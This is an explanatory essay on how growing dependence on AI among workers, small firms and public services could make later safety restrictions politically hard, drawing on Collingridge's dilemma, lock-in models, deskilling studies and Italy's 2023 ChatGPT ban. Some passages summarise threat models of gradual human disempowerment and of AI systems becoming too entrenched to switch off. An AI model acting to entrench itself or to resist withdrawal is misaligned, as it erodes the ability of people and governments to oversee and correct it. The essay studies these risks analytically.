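# How Societal Dependence on AI Makes Later Safety Restrictions Politically Hard

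## The claim, and the kinds of AI restriction it concerns

A society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when its workers, firms and public services would suffer a serious loss if the AI systems they use disappeared. Several writers on AI policy expect that once a society depends on AI, its government will find it politically hard to restrict AI for safety. Even a government that knows which system is dangerous and has the legal power to stop it would face objections from clinics that use the system to write patient notes, two-person firms that use it to do their accounts, and many voters who would call the decision unfair.

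The car posed the same difficulty. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but by then changing the car meant changing a great deal else. The example comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, and is retold in Croy (1996), *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

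### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched four years ago, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from a little over 900 million in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenAI's February count of 50 million subscribers excluded business plans, so the number of paying subscribers has grown a lot but may not have doubled.

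Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, across providers, in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's September report. The share was 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore, and it averaged 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The world figure had risen from 16.3% in the period before to 17.8% in the first quarter, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The estimate covers selected AI websites and apps but misses AI features inside office software and company systems, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains.

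For firms the numbers are thinner. More than 2 million businesses use OpenAI's models, by the company's own count, which TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) relays. This is one supplier's customer list, and it gives no share of all firms. The same announcement has a detail that may matter more for the political claim. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. Reliance can therefore deepen even where the number of users has stopped rising. (Use is still not dependence, which depends on what people could turn to instead and needs a measure of its own.)

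### Five kinds of restriction

A restriction is a binding safety limit on building, releasing, running or using an AI system. Governments can impose restrictions in several ways, which differ in how much they take away from people who already use AI.

A limit on training stops developers from building new models above some threshold. The fullest versions exist only as proposals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power, with all large groups of AI chips moved into monitored data centres. The United States went only as far as requiring developers to report very large training runs. President Biden created this requirement in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

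A condition on release lets a developer build a model but requires a test or imposes a duty before the public can use it. For example, since August 2023 China has required a security assessment for chatbots and similar public services that could sway opinion.

Limits on inputs apply to the chips, electricity or data centres that AI needs. The best-known example is the US export rules of October 2022, which restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

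A ban on use in a setting forbids a system in certain places or for certain purposes but leaves it on the market. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

Withdrawal takes away a system that people already use. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The authority acted to protect privacy and minors, so this was a safety measure only in a broad sense.

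The political claim is strongest for withdrawals and bans on use, because the people who lose something know they are losing it. A limit on training deprives users only of models that nobody has built yet, and Barnett would let existing models keep running for this reason. Restrictions can extend from training to use, though. If a developer has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control who runs it. If rival states do not trust each other's monitoring, Barnett expects that they may switch off their chips as a last resort, which would also deprive people of harmless models. A cap on electricity or data centres could have a similar but milder effect through higher prices or rationing.

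### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge called the general problem "the dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the society knows enough, change has become slow and expensive.

Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma tried to improve prediction, and he expected them to fail. Standard decision theory requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, but he argued that nobody can even complete the list for a new technology. The remaining option was to keep technologies changeable after they had been developed.

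Mature technologies are hard to change because of entrenchment. People have arranged work, skills, investment and law around them, so removing them would be disruptive. Collingridge emphasized interdependence, meaning that to change one mature technology, a society has to change many others that developed alongside it. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes a more political side of entrenchment, in which groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. Both may apply to AI. A firm can easily cancel a chatbot subscription, but it would then have to change the staffing, habits and other software it has fitted to the chatbot.

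Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in response to more pessimistic uses of his name. His remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and people can undo that damage soon and at small expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, sets out his practical advice. When nobody knows in advance what correcting a mistake would cost, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it turns out badly. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. He warned against long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, which may bring economies of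 scale while all goes well but make errors very expensive to reverse. Large AI data centres have all four features, and Barnett notes that investors are building them on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

Croy raises the objection that choosing the most corrigible path requires some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy's own, milder position is that knowledge about a new technology comes in degrees, and that it is enough for some of the options under development to be easy to reverse.

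This helps with AI, where the early ignorance is only partial. Researchers have already described the harms they fear most, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and the loss of human control over AI systems, though none has happened on a large scale. They disagree about how likely these harms are, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a given model has crossed the line. Still, a legislator in 2026 has much more to go on than one in 1908 did.

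### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the claim has five premises.

1. Reliance on AI grows faster than evidence of the harm it does.
2. A withdrawal then brings losses that are immediate and fall on identifiable people.
3. Those people organise against it, or firms that speak for them do.
4. The losers include groups with whom the public sympathises, so opponents fight the restriction as unfair.
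5. Governments then delay the restriction, weaken it or drop it.

The inference is that some safety rules have to be in place before dependence forms.

The second premise rests on an imbalance that *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds in innovation generally. The benefits of a new technology tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. Withdrawing a technology reverses this pattern, because particular people lose something on a known date in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody will experience as an event in their own lives.

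The fourth premise separates this argument from an ordinary story about lobbying. Voters have little pity for a software company that loses revenue, but a great deal for a disabled worker who loses the tool that lets her hold a job. Complaints about fairness are also common in regulatory fights. The same article lists the usual objections to controls on pollution and similar risks: the activity is too small to matter, it is too valuable, it has no acceptable alternative, or regulators are unfairly singling it out.

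Yet the article also provides evidence against the fifth premise. Advocates of control often lose at first but tend to win as the activity grows and engineers find cheaper ways to limit the damage. Regulators, for example, let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up, but they eventually succeeded without taking cars away. The article concludes that experience refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too late. Its conclusion is less hopeful for technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined, a description that fits AI.

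Whether delay is acceptable depends on whether the harm can be undone. By the article's own standard, the catching-up pattern counts as a success only where environmental damage can still be reversed after the delay. Barnett thinks this condition will not hold for AI, because a dangerous model, once trained, is so easy to copy that other states could not verify its deletion. People can accept a late restriction if they expect AI's harms to resemble smog, but not if they expect an irreversible catastrophe.

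The inference also depends on a comparison that the five premises leave out. Early restrictions meet resistance too, mainly from developers and investors, and the case for acting first requires this resistance to be weaker than later resistance. It also requires that a rule written early, on poor evidence, be good enough to be worth having. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. The argument for early AI rules tends to draw only on the second problem.

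### Who has put the argument for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the starkest account of dependence. It was written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that competition forces firms to hand decisions to AI or fall behind those that do, that people then lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and that switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary incentives and small steps, without a sudden leap in what AI can do, and that this loss could end in an existential catastrophe.

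In both papers, people gradually lose control because adopting AI is the sensible choice at each step. This doesn't require a fight over fairness or an organised group of sympathetic users. Barnett comes closer to the political claim. He writes that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible downsides become those of restraining it, and governments may face popular opposition to restraint. He adds that job losses or criminal misuse of AI could instead turn the public in favour of restraint. He doesn't discuss fairness as such either, so the fourth premise has the least support in this literature and needs support from elsewhere.

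Late restrictions might fail because of competition between states rather than dependence on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, likewise argues that competition between states makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. If they are right, a government could drop a restriction that its own citizens would have accepted, and from outside the failure would look much like one caused by dependence.

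Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, with people mobilising against AI as well as for it. The third premise also overlooks this opposition. People who lose work to AI can organise too, and they may attract as much sympathy as those who would lose access to it.

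## What it means to depend on AI

A person or organisation depends on an AI system if losing it would leave them worse off even after they had turned to the best fallback, which may be another model, older software or people. The size of the loss changes with time, because it takes a while to find a fallback and learn to work with it. A measure of dependence therefore needs a date:

D(t) = V − F(t)

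V is the value a user gets with the system, and F(t) is the value the same user gets from the best fallback t days after the withdrawal. Both must be measured in the same unit, which can be anything, such as clients served, patients seen or euros earned. If D is large on the first day but close to zero a month later, the withdrawal was a temporary disruption, whereas a D that is still large after a year means lasting harm to the user. If D is negative, the user does better without the system.

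Frequent use is a poor guide to dependence. Someone may ask a chatbot for a recipe every evening and lose almost nothing if it becomes unavailable, because a search engine finds recipes too. A clinic may use an AI interpreter only twice a month, for patients whose language nobody on the staff speaks, and have no fallback on those days. Habit can also mislead. A person who opens a chatbot by reflex will be irritated without it for a week or so, but their work may not suffer.

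D covers only what people can get done. Emotional attachment needs its own measure, because a replacement that does the same work does not make up for losing a model someone is attached to. Some users grieved for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, even though OpenAI offered them a more capable one.

How much a restriction covers determines whether reliance on one vendor amounts to dependence. If a regulator withdraws one company's model, the best fallback is a rival's model, and the user may lose a few days moving files and rewriting instructions. If the regulator withdraws every model above some level of capability, the same user has to fall back on a weaker model or on people, and D may be many times larger. Each user therefore has a separate D for every restriction that a government might impose.

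### Falling over months, rising over years

A hypothetical accounting practice with a staff of five uses AI to serve 100 clients. The day after the AI is withdrawn, it can serve 60. Over the next three months, the staff go back to their old spreadsheets, hire a temporary bookkeeper and stop writing reports that no client reads, and the number recovers to 85.

Ten years later the practice still serves 100 clients with AI, but nobody on the staff has trained to work without it. The people who knew the manual routine have retired, and the practice has rebuilt its filing, deadlines and fees around the software. If it lost the AI now, it could serve 40 clients on the first day and 60 after three months.

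| | Clients with AI | Day after withdrawal | Three months later | D on the first day | D after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 85 | 40 | 15 |
| Ten years on | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

D falls after any one withdrawal because people adapt, but the whole curve rises over the years because the fallback gets worse. After three months of adapting, the later practice's loss is still 40 clients, which is where the earlier practice's loss began. If recovery is steady, the loss over ninety days totals about 2,500 client-days for the early withdrawal and 4,500 for the late one, where a client-day is one client unserved for one day.

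The example assumes the AI stays the same. In practice it improves, and a firm that has used a better model to grow to 150 clients has more to lose, even if its staff have kept all their skills.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose accountants relied for years on software that automated one of their processes. Eventually neither they nor the firm as a whole could carry out the process without it, and switching to a less automated program threw the firm's work into disorder. The paper attributes the decline to a loop in which relying on the software made the accountants complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped practising the skill and checked the results less closely, which made them more reliant. Workers and managers may both fail to notice this while the software runs. An earlier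 paper by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, about a firm that discontinued its fixed-asset accounting software, uses the term "latent deskilling" for a loss of skill that becomes apparent only when the system is gone.

The researchers studied this one firm because it had lost skills, so the case can't show how common the problem is. They also count rule-based programs as "cognitive automation", so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. They accept that losing a skill does no harm once the skill is obsolete, as with changing gears by hand in an automatic car. This exception fits restrictions poorly, because a skill that AI has made obsolete becomes essential again when a government withdraws the AI.

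### Lock-in between users

Skills fade inside a firm, but a firm's fallback also depends on what other firms do. Lock-in is the self-reinforcing process by which each new adopter of a technology makes leaving it costlier for the others. The standard model comes from an economist, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, but everyone also gains from choosing what others have chosen, because a widely used technology gets improved faster and fits with more of what surrounds it. (A railway, to borrow an example from the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, gains from a track gauge when the lines it connects to use the same one.)

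For a buyer who prefers B, the payoffs are

A: a + s·n(A)
B: b + s·n(B)

where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already adopted each technology, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. This buyer will choose A anyway once n(A) − n(B) exceeds (b − a)/s. Suppose the buyer values B at 10 points more than A and each earlier adopter adds half a point. Then A needs a lead of more than 20 adopters. From that moment both kinds of buyer choose A, the lead can only grow, and B never gains another user. Which technology reaches its threshold first is a matter of chance.

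Arthur concluded that the winning technology may not be the better one in the long run, and that small incentives stop working once the market has tipped. With a lead of 100 adopters, A is worth 40 points more than B even to a buyer who would naturally prefer B. A subsidy of 5 or 10 points would not change that buyer's choice, and the subsidy needed grows with every new adopter. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that buyers' expectations can make this worse, since people may choose what they think others will choose.

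Nobody in Arthur's model gives up a technology, so the model has to be extended to cover a withdrawal. Here, A is doing a job with AI and B is doing it without. In the model, n(B) stops growing after the market tips, but in practice it shrinks as people retire, colleges drop courses and suppliers stop supporting older software. F, the value of the fallback, shrinks with it.

The model is also somewhat encouraging for a government that wants to restrict AI, because lock-in is mainly an obstacle to users who leave separately. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Paying a single driver to switch would be useless or harmful, but ordering every driver to switch on the same date could work, because each driver benefits when the others switch too. Similarly, if a government withdraws AI from a whole profession at once, demand for manual bookkeepers,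 courses and older software returns, and the fallback should improve faster than it would for one firm that gave up AI alone.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff to people who hand their thinking over to AI:

U = P(n)/C + r·n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the gain from doing as others do. In Arthur's model, a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. In Hila's, quality falls once n passes a threshold, because errors go unchecked and people lose the ability to judge the work. People may still keep delegating. To use invented figures, if C is 10 and P drops from 80 to 60, P/C falls from 8 to 6, but if r rises from 1 to 5 at the same time, the total rises from 9 to 11. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in", in which careful users also stop checking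 because it puts them at a disadvantage against everyone who doesn't check.

Dependence, as measured by D, can grow even while the service deteriorates. If the accounting practice could serve only 90 clients with AI after ten years, D would be 50 on the first day and 30 after three months, well above today's 40 and 15. Hila's argument is purely theoretical and includes no data on how P changes as adoption spreads. Hila also describes two ways out: a lasting minority of users who keep checking, and institutions that demand disclosure and audits.

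The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea of lock-in, hold that much of what others call lock-in is just the better product winning. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, gives the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video format as the two standard examples of an inferior product winning. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed both. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak, partly because Dvorak himself was probably involved in the most favourable test. They also pointed out that VHS had the longer playing time, and that buyers wanted to record a whole film.

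Applied to AI, the objection leaves D as large as before. A firm that adopted AI because it was better loses just as much in a withdrawal as a firm that drifted into it. But the objection does affect what a government can do about the loss. In the accounting example, today's practice has a fallback in good order, so the 15 clients it still lacks after three months reflect the AI's real superiority. Ten years later the figure is 40, and since the AI is no better than before, the extra 25 come from decay of the fallback. Training staff and maintaining older systems could win back some of those 25 clients, but the restriction would still lose the practice the other 15. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect most of the loss to come from the AI's superiority.

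### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 with almost no warning, while neighbouring countries kept their access. This let economists compare how work changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same days, a method known as difference-in-differences, but their results conflicted.

The most dramatic figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% on the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The paper measured output by software releases, which are finished versions ready to download. Only about 2.4% of the developers published one on a given day, and the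 ban cut that share by about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and even they showed no significant change on broader measures of activity.

Over the same days, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and used the anonymity network Tor more. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers had probably lost the two days to finding a way around the ban. If so, the best option for many of them was to regain access to ChatGPT.

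A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared the first four working days of the ban with the same weekdays of the week before. The 50% fall no longer appeared, and overall output did not change significantly, although Italian developers closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and requests for changes. Less experienced developers, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT, so D was briefly negative for them. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong code and that novices lost time on errors they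 could not spot.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They counted new projects, saved code changes and proposed code changes. By that count, Italian developers did 6.4% less during the ban. Novices, defined as the newest quarter of accounts, did 15.2% less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced developers showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is statistically weak.

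The longer window cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues find a drop of about 8% in the first week. The two teams also define novices differently and use different comparison countries and measures of work. Nobody has yet rerun one team's data with the other's method. Until someone does, the safest reading is that the average developer lost little, between nothing and 6%, and that we don't know whether the effect on beginners was positive or negative.

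The weekly figures are the closest available thing to a measured curve of D(t). Output was down 8% in the first week, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, roughly as expected if people were adapting, but it was down 7% in the fourth. Only the first week's drop is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the data neither confirm nor rule out the expected decline in D(t).

The teams even disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Google did not open Bard to the European Union until July 2023 and that Claude reached Europe only in May 2024, and they appear to be right about these dates. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported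 and 8.5% in projects that used other languages. This would fit with Copilot having reduced the effect of the loss, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and they conclude that few developers switched.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how share prices responded to Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They ranked listed Italian firms by how much of their staff's work ChatGPT could do or assist, and compared them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed firms underperformed by about 9%, and small and new firms did worse than large, established ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

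The 9% figure measures what investors feared, not how much work was lost. A firm that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about a thirteenth of one year's profit, and a share price reflects many years of profit. The exposed shares also did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues attribute to doubts about future regulation. Investors' fears may matter a good deal in politics, but they are not D. A smaller result from the same study comes closer to measuring D. Financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms.

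All four papers measure the systems of 2023. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's ban began, so hardly any firm can have reorganised around it. This corresponds to the start of the first row of the table in the accounting example. The ban was also unusually mild. Individuals could evade it with a VPN, although Bertomeu and colleagues note that staff at listed companies often could not because of rules on company networks. Most people also expected the service to return. If a government made a developer switch off a dangerous model, users could not regain access with a VPN.

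### Going without AI in 2025 and 2026

Later evidence comes from people who agreed to give up AI for a while, or who declined to. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two experiments in which experienced open-source programmers list the tasks they plan to do and a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each one. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so losing it would have saved these programmers time on average. The second began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. By then, many programmers were using agents that carry out whole tasks on their own.

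The second experiment ran into trouble because developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

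METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this contributed. A developer who turns down $50 an hour to work without AI might have accepted $150. The finding shows that developers are reluctant to work without AI, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and METR warns that developers' own estimates of their speed are unreliable. The finding also reveals a bias that will affect any voluntary study of dependence, because the tasks and people with the highest D drop out first. Among the tasks that remained, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, and neither result is clearly different from zero. METR believes the true gain is probably larger.

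Oh, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked ten heavy users of language models to go without them for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, a private English teacher, a content creator and a DJ. In their diaries, they described falling back on search engines and finding it tiring to think up keywords. They sent emails in imperfect English, gave up some tasks, and put others off until the study was over. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because she had underestimated how long it would take to find materials. Some asked colleagues for help, which embarrassed them, though two found people more useful than the model. Several understood their work better without the models and felt it was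 more their own.

The study had ten participants, no comparison group and no count of work done, so it can't be used to estimate D. Four days is also short enough for people to wait out the withdrawal, and one participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week. Everyone around the participants still had AI, and some participants felt they were falling behind. They would have worried less if their classmates and competitors had lost it too. The diaries are better evidence of how people adapt. Participants found other tools, but they also lowered their standards and dropped tasks, so a fallback that seems to restore the old amount of work may restore less.

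None of these withdrawals lasted more than four weeks, and no researcher has withdrawn AI from the same kind of firm twice, several years apart. The only evidence that D rises over the years is therefore the accounting-software case and a plausible theory. Firms and public services could test this more cheaply by working without AI for a day or two each year, much as they hold fire drills, and recording how much they could still do.

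## Who relies on AI: workers, small firms and public services

Nobody has measured dependence (D) for a whole group such as nurses or shopkeepers. But there are many surveys of AI use and scattered evidence about fallbacks. The best evidence of both kinds comes from the United States.

### Workers

In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running poll, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use had risen from 12% in autumn 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

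Much of this use is light, even among managers. In a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 35% of business executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% said one to five hours (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Gallup finds that 65% of employees in organisations with AI think it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. Workers whose jobs haven't changed much can go back to working without AI fairly easily.

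Workers mainly use generative AI to write, analyse documents and look things up, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a survey from the winter of 2025–26. Without AI, the same workers could usually still do these tasks, but more slowly. Two thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% of firms have cut jobs because of it, so most of the people who did the work before are still there. But firms that had spread AI across more departments, and invested more in reorganising around it, were also more likely to have cut jobs. The firms that would most need people to take over from AI are therefore more likely to have let some of them go.

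Organisations that keep their staff after adopting AI may still lose some of their skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations (colonoscopies). They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error running from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

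The study did not randomise patients, so the drop may have other causes. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the AI arrived, up from 795 in the three months before, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the old rate, so something besides skill had probably changed. Taken at face value, the figures are still worrying, because the doctors' detection rate was now 2.9 percentage points lower without the AI than with it, and both rates were lower than before the AI arrived.

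People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, and the other group scored 67%. The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career, but it suggests that the ability to work without AI may weaken fastest among new recruits.

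Some disabled workers use AI in place of help from another person. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, added an AI in 2023 that describes photographs. The volunteers are still available, but a blind employee can't show a confidential contract to a stranger, and may not want to ask for help many times a day. Without automatic captions, a deaf employee who uses them to follow meetings would need a human captioner, whom the employer has to book and pay. These workers' dependence on AI could be large and lasting, since practice does not restore sight or hearing.

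How much disabled workers would lose depends heavily on the restriction. Screen readers, dictation programs and automatic captions all existed before today's chatbots. A government could restrict frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) without restricting these tools. None of the surveys above reports disabled workers separately, so they don't show how many would be affected.

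### Small firms

Estimates of how many small firms use AI range from under a fifth to nearly three quarters. The low figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), in which fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts the same survey, shows the same pattern in August.

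People who run a business alone are even less likely to use AI. *The Main Street AI Paradox*, an AEO brief on very small businesses, reports that 8.4% of them do. One-person businesses make up 83.7% of American businesses, so if about 20% of the rest use AI, only about 10% of all businesses do.

Trade groups publish much higher numbers. The Connected Commerce Council's *AI at Work* claims that 53% of small businesses have adopted AI tools. The Council, which Amazon and Google have helped to fund, uses the figure to argue for a national AI law that would override state laws. TechNet's *Small businesses are embracing a broad range of e-commerce marketplaces* gives 71%, and the U.S. Chamber Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI* gives 43% for the smallest firms it covers.

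| Publisher | Businesses covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms with up to 4 employees | AI in any business function, past two weeks | Under 20% |
| U.S. Chamber Foundation | Firms with 2 to 9 employees | AI for work tasks | 43% |
| Connected Commerce Council | Small businesses | AI tools that help run the business | 53% |
| TechNet | Small retailers selling on online marketplaces | Regular use of AI tools | 71% |

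Part of the gap comes from which firms the pollsters reach. TechNet's retailers already sell online, so they are not typical. The Council polls leaders of firms with up to 499 employees, according to *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses*, while 57% of American firms have fewer than five, by Allen's figures. The Council weights its sample to match official data, but it recruits online, and owners who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with software than those who don't.

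Weighting firms by size can alone greatly change the measured rate of AI use. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of staff. Allen cites another survey, also weighted by staff, in which the share was 78%.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked about any business function instead, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose from about 5% to about 12%. The Council's 2024 survey, described in *New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Eager to Add Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), used a looser definition that included virtual assistants such as Siri, so a business owner who dictated a reminder to a phone might have counted as an AI user.

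Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI. It may miss some casual use, since workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function.

The Council also reports that 53% of small-business leaders call AI tools critical to their success. That figure measures opinion, and it probably doesn't describe the same firms as the adoption figure, because then every adopter would have to regard AI as critical. *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026) adds that 59% of small businesses would have to abandon AI tools if costs or regulatory burdens rose. The Council presents this as a warning against regulation, but a firm that would give up AI over a modest extra cost would lose little by doing so, unless it is too short of cash to pay.

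If a government restricted AI across the board, a small firm would probably have a worse fallback than a large one. *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024) points out that small firms can use AI for marketing, web design and customer service instead of hiring specialists or paying an outside company. Both alternatives are expensive. Without AI, a company with 500 employees could move someone over from another department, but a two-person shop that doesn't need a full-time designer would have to pay for one by the hour or do without. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, investors marked down small and new firms more than large ones, though even a small listed company is much bigger than a shop.

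If only one vendor's model disappears, large companies may instead be hurt more than small ones. A two-person firm that uses a chatbot through a website can subscribe to a rival the same afternoon, while a large company may have built the model into dozens of programs. After a worldwide outage of Claude in June 2026, Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, warned that keeping a second model ready is costly because a company must keep testing its systems with each model it might use.

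### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense recently had to make this kind of switch. In late 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff used it much like a chatbot, to turn raw information into readable intelligence, and it was not connected to weapons controls. Claude also ran inside Maven Smart System, the contractor Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing military data.

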